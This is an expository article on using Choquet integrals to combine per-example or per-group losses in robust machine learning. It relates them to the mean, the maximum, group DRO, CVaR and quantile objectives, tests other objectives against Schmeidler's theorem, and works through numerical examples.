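# Choquet integrals for combining losses in robust machine learning

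## Average loss, worst-case loss and the Choquet integral

The Choquet integral averages a list of numbers, with the weight on each number depending on which others are larger. It dates from the 1950s, and economists later used it to describe choices under uncertainty. In machine learning, it can serve as a training objective. A learning algorithm typically has many losses, one for each training example or group of users, and must combine them into a single number to minimise. The usual choices are the average and the maximum. Both are special cases of the Choquet integral, as are many rules between them.

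### The average and the maximum

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on a data item. The simplest loss for a classifier is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If ℓᵢ is the loss on item i, the list ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ is the model's loss profile. An aggregation is any rule that turns a loss profile into one number to minimise.

By far the most common aggregation is the mean. Training on it goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM): among the available models, choose the one with the smallest value of

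(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

"Risk" is the traditional word for the expected loss on fresh data. If the training examples are a random sample from the population on which the model will be used, their mean loss is a good estimate of that risk. Holland and Tanabe (2023), in *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk*, point out that using empirical risk minimization (ERM) also means choosing, usually without saying so, to treat the expected value as the right property of the losses to care about. They see no reason beyond technical convenience and precedent to consider only the expected value. A model with the lowest possible average loss can still do badly on rare classes or under-represented groups, and it can fail when the data shift or a rare catastrophe occurs.

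A network trained by ERM can be much less accurate on some groups than on average. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an image dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds mostly over land. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird over land. A standard image network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. On CelebA, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark in images of celebrity faces, average accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. The smallest group in CelebA was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. On a third dataset, made of pairs of sentences that may or may not contradict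 each other, the two figures were 82.5% and 65.7%.

The 56 images make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training data, so misclassifying all of them would lower a model's average training accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Average test accuracy is often weighted by group sizes in the training data too. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses this weighting and notes that it makes disparities between groups less visible.

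The opposite choice is to minimise the largest loss in the profile. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) gives a simple argument for this in the case where some available model classifies all m training examples correctly. One mistake adds only 1/m to the average zero-one loss, so an optimiser that stops when the average is a little above 1/m may leave an example misclassified. Bringing the maximum below 1 ensures that every example is classified correctly.

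Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the same idea to whole distributions of data. The designer specifies an ambiguity set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, and training minimises the worst expected loss over that set:

minimise over models: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[loss]

*Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2022) describes the typical ambiguity set as containing every distribution within some small distance of the training distribution. DRO reduces to ERM if the set contains only the training distribution, and to minimizing the maximum loss if it includes every way of reweighting the training examples. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that large generic sets may lead to a model being trained for distributions that nobody would expect to see.

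Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) restricts the ambiguity set to mixtures of groups that the designer defines beforehand. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group mean losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Group DRO therefore minimises the largest group mean loss. It needs a group label for every training example, but not for examples at test time. In the CelebA experiment, with early stopping for both methods, worst-group accuracy was 25.0% when training minimised average loss and 88.3% with group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.8%.

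That was probably a good trade on CelebA, but the maximum discards a great deal of information. Suppose three groups A, B and C have losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The maximum is 0.9, and it would still be 0.9 if B and C also had losses of 0.9. As long as A stays the worst group, improving B or letting C get worse does not change the objective. The mean does not distinguish these losses from a loss of 0.5 on every group, since it is 0.5 in both cases. Sometimes the worst-case loss cannot rank models at all. Holland and Tanabe give the example of estimating the mean of a normally distributed quantity under squared error. Possible observations lie arbitrarily far from any estimate, so the worst-case loss is infinite for every candidate.

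### Weighting sets of items

One compromise is a weighted average, with weights of, for example, 0.5 on group A, 0.3 on B and 0.2 on C. This works if the designer knows in advance that A will have the highest loss. If C has the highest loss instead, its weight is still 0.2. The Choquet integral avoids this by assigning weights to sets of groups and using the ranking of the losses to derive the weight on each loss from them.

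A capacity μ is a function that assigns each set of items a number from 0 to 1. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) states the standard conditions: the empty set gets 0, the set of all items gets 1, and adding items to a set never lowers its number. A probability satisfies these conditions too, but a capacity, unlike a probability, need not be additive, so the number it assigns to the union of two disjoint sets can differ from the sum of their numbers.

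To compute the Choquet integral of a loss profile:

1. Sort the losses from largest to smallest, so that ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂ ≥ … ≥ ℓₙ.
2. For each k, let Aₖ be the set of items with the k largest losses, and let A₀ be the empty set.
3. Multiply each loss by the rise in the capacity when its item joins, and add up:

C(ℓ) = Σₖ ℓₖ · [μ(Aₖ) − μ(Aₖ₋₁)]

Suppose the designer has set μ(A) = 0.5, μ(AB) = 0.8 and μ(ABC) = 1, where AB stands for the set containing A and B. With losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 the groups are already in order. Group A gets weight 0.5. When B joins, the capacity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so B gets 0.3; C takes the remaining 0.2. The integral is

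0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.45 + 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.62

against a mean of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.9. The weights can never be negative, because a capacity never falls, and they always sum to 1.

Slicing the losses by height, which is how mathematicians usually define the integral, gives the same number. As a threshold t rises from 0, we record the capacity of the set of groups whose loss is at least t. Up to 0.1 that set is ABC, with capacity 1. From 0.1 to 0.5 it is AB, with capacity 0.8, and from 0.5 to 0.9 it is A alone, with capacity 0.5. The area under this step function is 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62. If A and B both had a loss of 0.7, the calculation would use the capacity of AB but not that of A or B alone, so their order in the sorting would not matter.

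Setting μ(AB) = 0.8 means that the integral equals 0.8 when A and B have a loss of 1 and C has a loss of 0. To choose a capacity, a designer therefore decides, for each set of groups, how bad it would be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if the model failed completely on those groups and were perfect on the rest.

The calculation above needed only three values because the losses fell in the order A, B, C. Other orders use μ(B), μ(C), μ(AC) and μ(BC). With n items there are 2ⁿ − 2 values to choose besides the two fixed ones, which means 6 for three groups and 14 for the four groups of Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a supplementary experiment with 64 groups, which would require about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. That is too many to set by hand, so usable capacities need some simplifying structure.

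The simplest structure makes the capacity depend only on how many items a set contains. For three groups it then takes just two numbers, the weight of any single group and the weight of any pair:

| Aggregation | Any one group | Any two groups | All three | Weights on the sorted losses | Result for 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.90 |
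| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.10 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.50 |
| Worked example | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.62 |

The Choquet integral equals the mean when μ(S) is the share of items in S, the maximum when μ(S) = 1 for every nonempty set, and the minimum when μ(S) = 0 for every set except the full one. A capacity of 1 on any single group means that one group failing is as bad as all groups failing. Training with group DRO makes this strong assumption.

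### Additive and submodular capacities

The values μ(A) = 0.5, μ(AB) = 0.8 and μ(ABC) = 1 specify only part of the capacity, and the designer's choice of the remaining values changes how the objective behaves.

One completion sets μ(B) = 0.3 and μ(C) = 0.2, with μ(AC) = 0.7 and μ(BC) = 0.5. This capacity is additive, meaning that the weight of the union of two disjoint sets is the sum of their weights. It is therefore a probability distribution over the groups, and the Choquet integral becomes the ordinary expectation, as *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) notes. Each group keeps its own weight whatever the order of the losses, so swapping the losses of A and C, so that A has 0.1 and C has 0.9, lowers the result from 0.62 to 0.38. At the group level, ERM also uses an additive capacity, in which each group's weight is its share of the training data. For waterbirds over land, that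 weight is 0.012, while Group DRO gives the same group a weight of 1.

The worked example in the table is a different completion, with 0.5 for every single group and 0.8 for every pair. Now the swap changes nothing: whichever group is worst gets weight 0.5, and the result is 0.62 both times. This capacity is not additive, since A and B weigh 0.5 each but only 0.8 together. It is submodular, which means that an item never adds more weight to a larger set than to a smaller one contained in it. Group B adds 0.5 to the empty set, 0.3 to a set that already holds one group and 0.2 to a set that holds two. An equivalent test, often easier to check, is that for every two sets S and T

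μ(S ∪ T) + μ(S ∩ T) ≤ μ(S) + μ(T)

An additive capacity passes with equality, so it counts as submodular as well. The maximum passes. The minimum and the median do not.

Submodularity matters because the Choquet integral is convex exactly when the capacity is submodular. Convex means that blending two loss profiles never gives a worse result than the same blend of their two results. Convexity fails if μ(A) = 0.5 and μ(AB) = 0.8 stay the same but μ(B) drops to 0.1, so that B adds 0.1 on its own and 0.3 when it joins A. A profile with a loss of 1 on A alone then scores 0.5 and one with a loss of 1 on B alone scores 0.1, for an average of 0.3. The profile halfway between them has a loss of 0.5 on both A and B and scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is worse than that average. With μ(B) = 0.5, the halfway profile still scores 0.4, but the average rises to 0.5, so these profiles no longer violate convexity.

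Convexity helps with training because, if each loss is convex in the model's parameters, the whole objective is convex too, and an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The benefit is smaller for deep networks, whose losses are not convex. Even for these networks, a submodular capacity connects the objective to DRO, because the integral equals the worst expected loss over a particular ambiguity set, the core.

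Checking only disjoint sets is not enough to show that a capacity is submodular. Suppose a capacity on three groups, A, B and C, gives weight 0.5 to each single group and each pair, and weight 1 to all three together. No union of disjoint sets weighs more than the sum of its parts. But AB and BC, which overlap in B, fail the test because their union and intersection weigh 1 + 0.5 in total, while AB and BC weigh only 0.5 + 0.5. Adding C to B adds no weight, but adding C to AB adds 0.5. An objective built on this capacity would not be convex.

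### Where the integral comes from

*Theory of capacities* (Choquet, 1954) addresses a problem in the mathematics of electric and gravitational potentials. The Newtonian capacity of a body is the charge that a conductor of that shape holds at a fixed voltage. Mathematicians can approximate the capacity of a complicated set from the inside or from the outside, and Choquet showed that the two approximations agree for a very broad class of sets. Newtonian capacity is not additive, because two conductors close together hold less charge than the same two far apart, so Choquet systematically studied non-additive set functions. Choquet solved the problem using the inequality given above for submodular capacities, and called this property strong sub-additivity.

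The same paper gives a more intuitive example: the probability that a particle wandering at random from a fixed starting point meets a given target before it reaches the boundary of the region. Enlarging the target raises this probability, but by less when the target already catches many of the paths.

Choquet introduced the integral 134 pages into the paper, as an auxiliary device to define when a sequence of capacities converges. He then proved that the integral is sub-additive (the integral of a sum is at most the sum of the integrals) exactly when the capacity is strongly sub-additive, and warned that a capacity that is only sub-additive is not enough. Because the integral scales in proportion to the losses, its sub-additivity is equivalent to convexity.

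Economists came to the Choquet integral through a puzzle about betting. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices that many reasonable people make deliberately and that no assignment of probabilities can explain. In the best-known case, which Fröhlich and Williamson retell for machine learning readers, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A person picks an urn and a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they strictly prefer to bet on the first urn. Yet indifference between the colours in the second urn implies a probability of 0.5 for each, which should make the two urns equally attractive.

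If beliefs need not be additive, the conflict disappears. Red and black from the second urn can each have a weight of 0.4, while "red or black" keeps its weight of 1. A bet on red from the second urn is then worth 0.4 × $100 = $40, compared with $50 for the first urn. In *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, Schmeidler (1989) developed this into a full theory of choice, in which people weigh outcomes by a non-additive probability and the Choquet integral replaces expected value. In *Integral representation without additivity*, Schmeidler (1986) had already worked out which aggregations are Choquet integrals.

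Economists mostly write about gains. A cautious person gives uncertain gains too little weight, so the weights on the parts sum to less than the weight on the whole. For losses, the inequality is reversed. Someone who bets on red from the second urn misses out on $100 if the ball is black, and the weight on that event is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The weights on red and black now sum to 1.2, and the capacity is submodular.

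An engineer with a fixed training set knows the frequencies in the data, as with Ellsberg's first urn, and so does not quite face the ambiguity of his second. Fröhlich and Williamson argue that the engineer has good reason to doubt that these frequencies match the true ones, and so introduces some uncertainty on purpose, which they call "hallucinated ambiguity". They use Choquet integrals in place of the expectation in the training objective, mainly those whose capacity depends only on probability.

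The wider field of robust learning has been slower to adopt the integral. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad class of existing methods by three choices: a reference distribution, an ambiguity set around it, and a principle for resolving the ambiguity into one objective. It combines the losses in a batch using τ · log Σ p_g exp(ℓ_g/τ), where p_g is the reference weight of group g. This tends to the maximum loss as τ approaches 0 and to the weighted mean as τ grows. The paper names the Choquet integral as a future extension that might make the framework more expressive.

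### What the items can be

Nothing in the definition says what the entries of a loss profile have to be. Five kinds come up in robust learning:

- Samples: one loss for each training example, as in ERM.
- Groups: the mean loss of each predefined part of the data, as in group DRO.
- Environments: the mean loss under each of several conditions, such as different hospitals or cameras. Hanselle and colleagues test image classifiers on 19 families of corruption, among them kinds of noise and blur, and each family could supply one entry.
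- Input perturbations: the losses on slightly altered versions of a single input. Adversarial training takes the maximum of these. A milder method, probabilistically robust learning, takes a high quantile, so that a small share of the alterations may fail.
- Candidate labels: the losses that a prediction would incur under each label that might be correct, for use when annotations are unreliable. A pessimist takes the largest. Label relaxation takes the smallest over a set of admissible label distributions, which is one of the few places in this field where an optimistic rule has a clear purpose.

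A designer can also nest these aggregations. Adversarial training, for example, takes the maximum over perturbations of each input and then the mean over inputs, and a Choquet integral could replace either step. The choice of items deserves as much thought as the choice of capacity, because the integral cannot recover differences that the designer has already averaged away. A group in which half the examples have a loss of 1 and half have a loss of 0 enters the profile as 0.5, just like a group in which every example has a loss of 0.5. This matters when conditions change within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that most of the methods compared lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds with a different mix of species in the minority group.

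Most work on Choquet integrals in machine learning combines criteria or features rather than losses. In multicriteria decision aid, the study of transparent scoring models for decisions that a person will make, the integral merges several criteria into one score, and the capacity expresses how the criteria interact. The integral can also be a layer in a neural network. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) belongs to this line of work and concerns image models that first score human-readable concepts and then compute a prediction from those scores. In such models the integral is computed at every prediction, whereas an integral over losses is outside the model and affects only which parameters training selects. The two uses also call for different capacities. Two features can be worth more together than the sum of their separate weights, and a model that combines features should reflect that. In an objective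 that combines losses, the same pattern means that the capacity is not submodular, so the integral is not convex.

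## Checking whether a robust objective is a Choquet integral

A robust objective is usually given as a formula or an ambiguity set, without a capacity. If the objective is a Choquet integral, it still has a capacity, which shows how heavily the objective penalizes each pattern of failure. Checking three properties is enough to determine whether an objective is a Choquet integral.

### Schmeidler's theorem

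The test is Schmeidler's theorem of 1986. In the form that *Aggregate then evaluate* gives, an aggregation R is the Choquet integral for some capacity if and only if it is:

- monotone: raising some losses and lowering none never lowers R;
- normalised: a loss of 1 on every item gives R = 1;
- comonotonic additive: R(ℓ + m) = R(ℓ) + R(m) whenever ℓ and m are comonotonic, meaning that they never rank two items in opposite orders.

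Monotonicity needs checking because penalties on spread can violate it. Take the mean loss plus twice the standard deviation as the objective. With two equally weighted items, losses of 0 and 1 score 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while losses of 1 and 1 score 1. A model could therefore lower its score by getting worse on the first item. Normalisation just sets the units, and the mean satisfies it but the sum does not.

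Comonotonic additivity is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose each group's loss is the sum of a prediction error and a penalty for overconfidence. If both parts are highest on group A, lower on B and lowest on C, adding them cannot even out the differences between groups, and a Choquet integral of the total equals the sum of the integrals of the parts. If one part is highest on A and the other on C, the total may be more even than either part. The condition does not apply to such pairs, so a robust objective can give the total a lower value than the sum of its values for the parts. For example, the profiles (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a maximum of 1, and their sum, (1, 1), also has a maximum of 1 rather than 2.

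Comonotonic additivity gives two quick checks, and an objective R that fails either one is not a Choquet integral. Any loss profile is comonotonic with itself, so doubling every loss must double R. It is also comonotonic with any constant profile, so adding 0.1 to every loss must add 0.1 to R.

The proof is short, and its first step is useful in practice:

1. For each set S, define μ(S) as the value of R on the profile with a loss of 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Monotonicity and normalisation make μ a capacity. (The empty set gets 0 because additivity gives R(0) = R(0) + R(0).)
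2. Cut the profile into layers by height, as in the last section. Losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on A, B and C are a layer of height 0.1 on ABC, one of height 0.4 on AB and one of height 0.4 on A.
3. These sets are nested, so the layers are comonotonic and R of the profile is the sum of R over the layers.
4. A layer of height 0.4 on A contributes 0.4 · μ(A). Adding a layer to itself shows this for whole multiples and fractions, and monotonicity extends it to every height in between.
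5. The total is 0.1 · μ(ABC) + 0.4 · μ(AB) + 0.4 · μ(A), which is the Choquet integral.

Conversely, two comonotonic profiles can be sorted in the same order, which also sorts their sum. The Choquet integral therefore gives all three the same weights, so the integral of the sum equals the sum of the two integrals.

Step 1 gives the only capacity that could work, so anyone with code for an objective can test it numerically. They can find the capacity's values by evaluating the objective on profiles of zeros and ones, use them to compute the Choquet integral of a profile with intermediate losses, and compare the result with the objective's value on that profile. A profile of n losses needs only n values of the capacity, one for each set of the k largest losses, so the comparison takes little compute even with thousands of items. One mismatch shows that the objective is not a Choquet integral,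 but no number of matches proves that it is.

The formula alone is often enough to show that an objective is not a Choquet integral. As long as the ranking of the losses stays the same, a Choquet integral is a weighted sum of the losses with fixed weights, so its slope can change only where two losses tie. An objective that curves or has a kink where no losses tie is therefore not a Choquet integral.

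### Submodular capacities and the core

If the capacity is submodular, the Choquet integral is also a worst case. The core of a capacity μ is the set of probability distributions Q with Q(S) ≤ μ(S) for every set S, and

C(ℓ) = max over Q in the core of E_Q[ℓ]

Minimising the integral is therefore DRO with the core as the ambiguity set. The capacity from the last section gives 0.5 to every single group, 0.8 to every pair and 1 to all three. Distributions in its core therefore give no group more than 0.5 and no pair more than 0.8, so every group gets at least 0.2. For losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on A, B and C, the worst distribution in the core gives the groups probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These are the weights that the sorting procedure produced, so the expected loss is again 0.62.

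Cutting the profile into layers again shows why the two always agree. The expected loss under Q is the sum of each layer's height times Q of its set, and the integral is the same sum with μ in place of Q. If Q is in the core, Q of each set is at most μ of that set, so the expected loss is at most the integral. The sorted weights give an expected loss equal to the integral, and they are themselves a distribution in the core. Each item's sorted weight is the amount it adds to μ when it joins all the items with larger losses. By submodularity, this is at most what it would add when joining only those in a given set S, so the sorted weights of the items in S sum to at most μ(S).

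That last step fails for other capacities, and the core can even be empty. An example is the capacity from the last section that assigns 0.5 to every single group and every pair. A distribution in its core would give each pair at most 0.5, so each of the three groups would get at least 0.5, and the total would be at least 1.5, which exceeds 1.

Papers about gains reverse the inequality. *Aggregate then evaluate* and Ghossoub, Saunders and Zhang's *Bounds on Choquet Risk Measures in Finite Product Spaces with Ambiguous Marginals* both define the core by Q(S) ≥ μ(S). Under this definition, a submodular capacity has an empty core unless it is additive, so copying the formula into code for losses will give the wrong core.

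For submodular capacities, this compromise between the mean and the maximum is a worst case over the distributions in the core. That is a weak objection to it, because the mean is also a worst case, over a set with one distribution in it. The size and contents of the core matter more. Group DRO has every distribution over the groups in its core, so it can put all the weight on one group. In the example above, every group keeps a weight of at least 0.2, so improving any of them always lowers the objective.

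A better version of the objection is that a capacity fixes the score only when every loss is 0 or 1, so other objectives may agree with the Choquet integral in those cases but differ on partial failures. Fröhlich and Williamson compare two risk measures that agree in this way. MaxVar is the expected value of the larger of two independent draws from the losses. The Dutch risk measure is the average loss after every loss below the mean is raised to the mean. If a share t of the losses are 1 and the rest are 0, both equal 2t − t². They differ on equally likely losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, where MaxVar, which is the Choquet integral, is 0.68 and the Dutch measure is 0.63.

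The Choquet integral is always the stricter of the two in such comparisons. Among worst-case objectives that agree with a submodular capacity on complete failures, it gives the highest score to partial ones. A designer who sets the capacity based only on complete failures therefore also gets the most pessimistic treatment of partial failures. The integral's values are worth checking on a few realistic profiles for this reason, though I don't think its pessimism is a reason to avoid it.

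### Objectives that pass the test

Several well-known objectives have capacities that are almost linear in an ordinary probability P, such as the share of the training data. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) studies capacities of the form μ(A) = b·P(A) + a, cut off at 0 and 1. The first four rows of the table have this form. Its results are for losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on three equally weighted groups.

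| Objective | Capacity of a non-empty set A | Submodular? | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | (1−ε)P(A) + ε | Yes | ε = 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Total-variation ball | min(P(A) + ρ, 1) | Yes | ρ = 0.2 | 0.66 |
| CVaR at level α | min(P(A)/(1−α), 1) | Yes | α = 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Weighted maximum and minimum | a, or 1 if A holds every item | Only if a = 1 | a = 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Quantile | 1 if P(A) > ρ, otherwise 0 | Only if it equals the maximum | ρ = 0.4 | 0.50 |

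Contamination models data that come from P with probability 1−ε and from an unknown source otherwise. In the worst case, the unknown source produces only the item with the largest loss, so the objective is (1−ε) times the mean plus ε times the maximum. The total-variation ball contains every distribution that differs from P by at most ρ on every set. The worst distribution in the ball moves probability ρ from the smallest losses to the largest. In the example, this raises the mean from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.66.

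The capacity for CVaR, the average of the worst 1−α share of the losses, comes from the pari-mutuel model of horse-race betting, in which a bookmaker multiplies the fair price of every bet by the same factor but never charges more than the prize. Corsato and colleagues point out that a bet on a very unlikely event then has a price close to zero, although the bookmaker may have a fixed cost for each bet. A constant a > 0 covers that cost.

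The same constant can do harm when applied to training losses. On the 4,795 training images of Waterbirds, a total-variation ball with ρ = 0.1 puts just over 10% of the weight on the single worst image, which may be mislabeled. CVaR at level 0.9 gives that image 0.2%. Fröhlich and Williamson see little practical motivation for capacities that jump as soon as a set is non-empty.

An average of Choquet integrals is a Choquet integral whose capacity is the average of their capacities. Adversarial training minimizes the average over inputs of the maximum loss over perturbations. Each maximum is a Choquet integral, so the whole objective is too. If the items are all the pairs of an input and a perturbation, the capacity of a set is the share of inputs that appear in at least one of its pairs.

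### Optimism and quantiles

Capacities that are not submodular can express optimism as well as pessimism. The simplest example is a weighted average of the maximum and minimum losses. Its capacity, which Corsato and colleagues call the Hurwicz capacity, assigns the value a to every set except the empty set and the full set. With a = 0.5, it is the capacity with the empty core.

A subtler mixture, with b = 2 and a = −0.5, gives three equally weighted groups a capacity of 1/6 for any single group and 5/6 for any pair. This objective penalizes failure in one group less than the mean does, and failure in two groups more. Its weights on the sorted losses are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, so it is a softened median.

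The Choquet integral under the Hurwicz capacity with a = 0.5 is not convex. The loss profiles (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both score 0.5, but the profile halfway between them, (0.5, 1, 0.5), scores 0.75. Averaging two models' losses can therefore give a worse score than either model has.

Adversarial training protects against every allowed perturbation of an input, however rare. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed tolerating failure on a small share ρ of these perturbations. Each input's score is a quantile of its perturbation losses, the smallest number that at most a share ρ of them exceed. With ten equally likely perturbations and ρ = 0.2, the score is the third-largest loss. This is a Choquet integral whose capacity is 0 for any set of one or two perturbations and 1 for any set of three or more.

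They justify this tolerance by arguing that a few rare perturbations cause most of the increase in error that comes from requiring full robustness. They prove a version of this claim for linear classifiers that separate two bell-shaped clouds of points in d dimensions. For any fixed ρ with 0 < ρ ≤ 1/2, the gap between the best achievable robust error and the best ordinary error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. When ρ = 0, the gap does not vanish as d grows.

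But a quantile is hard to minimise because it isn't convex. In the example with ten perturbations, a profile with a loss of 1 on two perturbations scores 0, and so does one with a loss of 1 on two others. Their average has a loss of 0.5 on four perturbations and scores 0.5. Robey and colleagues therefore train on CVaR at level 1−ρ, the tightest convex upper bound on the quantile. For each input, the algorithm samples perturbations, adjusts a threshold towards the quantile, and updates the network using the losses above the threshold.

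Replacing the quantile with the CVaR bound changes which losses determine the objective. With ten perturbations and ρ = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the two largest losses, whose sizes don't affect the quantile.

In Robey and colleagues' experiments, the method still did well on the measure it was designed for, the share of test images on which a model withstands at least 99% of random perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 88.6%, while the best of the other methods, an adversarial training method called DALE, reached 82.9%. It also classified 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 94.4% for ERM and 84.4% for a standard form of adversarial training. However, its accuracy was only 0.7% against perturbations that an attacker had searched for, compared with 50.0% for DALE. Tolerating rare perturbations is reasonable for random noise,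 but an attacker will look for the ones that the objective tolerates.

### Objectives that fail the test

Many popular objectives are not Choquet integrals. In this table, all three items have the same weight. The profiles (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are comonotonic and add up to (2, 1, 0), so the last two columns would be equal for a Choquet integral.

| Objective | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | Sum of the two results | (2, 1, 0) |
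|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilting, t = 1 | 0.453 | 0.763 | 1.216 | 1.309 |
| KL ball, radius 0.148 | 0.600 | 0.899 | 1.499 | 1.436 |
| Chi-square ball, radius 0.25 | 0.569 | 0.902 | 1.471 | 1.408 |
| Wasserstein ball, radius 0.2 | 0.533 | 0.867 | 1.400 | 1.200 |

Exponential tilting, (1/t) · log E[exp(tℓ)], is the objective of Hanselle and colleagues from the last section, with t = 1/τ. It passes the check of adding a constant to every loss but fails the doubling check. At t = 1, (1, 0, 0) scores 0.453 and (2, 0, 0) scores 1.14, which is more than twice as much. How much the objective emphasizes large losses therefore depends on the units of the loss. Robey and colleagues object that t has no clear relationship to the robustness of the trained model, and that gradients become unstable when t is large.

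KL and chi-square balls contain the distributions within a given KL or chi-square divergence of P. Their worst-case losses pass both quick checks and are monotone and convex. They are still not Choquet integrals, because no single distribution is worst for both (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). In the KL ball, the worst distribution is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) for the first profile and about (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) for the second. The worst distribution for their sum lies between these two, at about (0.58, 0.28, 0.14).

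A core has flat sides and corners, and the same corner is worst for every loss profile with a given ranking. These balls have round boundaries, so the worst distribution can change when the sizes of the losses change, even if their ranking does not. For the chi-square ball, the curved boundary produces a standard deviation term: when the radius r is small enough, the worst-case expected loss is the mean plus √r times the standard deviation.

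A Wasserstein ball limits the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the table, this limit is 0.2, and the three items lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. For (1, 0, 0), the adversary moves 0.2 of probability from the second item to the first. For (1, 1, 0), it moves 0.2 from the third to the second. Each move adds 0.2 to the expected loss. For (2, 1, 0), the adversary can make only one of these moves, or part of each, so the expected loss again rises by only 0.2.

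Wasserstein DRO often also fails this check for a more basic reason. If the adversary can move a training example to a new input, the objective depends on the model's loss at that input, which is not in the loss profile. Two models with identical training losses can then have different objective values, so the objective is not a function of those losses.

There are exceptions. If the Wasserstein distance treats all different items as equally far apart, its ball is a total-variation ball and passes. With only two items, all the balls pass, because any closed interval of probabilities for the first item is a core. Any ball large enough to contain every distribution also passes, because it gives the maximum loss, which is a Choquet integral.

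### Group DRO on individual examples

An ambiguity set can fail the test even if it has flat sides and corners. Suppose training examples A and B form one group and C forms another. Group DRO's ambiguity set contains all mixtures of the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If A, B and C have losses of 1, 0 and 0.6, the group means are 0.5 and 0.6, so the worst-case loss is 0.6.

The largest probability that any mixture gives to a set is the set's upper probability, and it is the only candidate for the capacity. A alone has 0.5, and A and C together have 1, because the mixture may put everything on C. The sorted order is A, C, B, and the Choquet integral is

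1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) + 0 × 0 = 0.8

The core of this capacity is larger than the set of mixtures. It contains (0.5, 0, 0.5), which gives the expected loss of 0.8. Group DRO excludes that distribution because A and B must have equal weight, but the upper probabilities do not reflect this restriction.

Group DRO is a Choquet integral of the group losses, but generally not of the individual losses. Replacing it with the Choquet integral of the individual losses with respect to its upper probability would never lower the objective and could raise it considerably.

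The replacement can also make the objective non-convex because, as Corsato and colleagues note, an upper probability need not be submodular. For example, if the groups are AB and CD, with equal weights inside each, the sets AC and AD both have an upper probability of 0.5. Their union ACD has an upper probability of 1 and their intersection A has 0.5. These add up to 1.5, but submodularity would allow at most 1, the total for AC and AD. Group DRO itself remains convex in the losses.

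### Quasi-sums, a rival family

Comonotonic additivity is a choice, and other axioms lead to other ways of aggregating losses. Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2025), in *Aggregating Algorithm and Axiomatic Loss Aggregation*, studied online learning, in which a learner makes one prediction after another with the help of several experts. They require an aggregation that is continuous, strictly increases with every loss and gives 0 when all losses are 0. They also require associativity, meaning that splitting the sequence of losses in two, aggregating each part and then aggregating the two results gives the same answer as aggregating everything at once.

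Every aggregation with these properties is a quasi-sum,

u⁻¹(u(ℓ₁) + u(ℓ₂) + … + u(ℓₙ))

for some continuous, strictly increasing function u with u(0) = 0. The choice u(x) = x gives the ordinary sum, and u(x) = x² gives the square root of the sum of squares. A convex u penalises extreme losses, while a concave u accepts a few of them in exchange for many very small ones.

Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues saw this pattern when they combined nine simple classifiers to predict the weather on the Zugspitze, a German mountain. With u(x) = x¹⁰, very large losses disappeared but many predictions were mediocre. With u(x) = √x, many losses were close to zero and some were high. They warn against asking which aggregation did better, because each defines a different objective.

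Associativity separates the two families. The Choquet integral with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the sorted losses satisfies the other three axioms, but even the mean is not associative. The mean of 1 and 0 is 0.5, and the mean of 1 and 0.5 is 0.75, but the mean of 1, 1 and 0 is 0.67. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues call associativity arguably the most contested of their axioms and say that the proof relies mostly on it.

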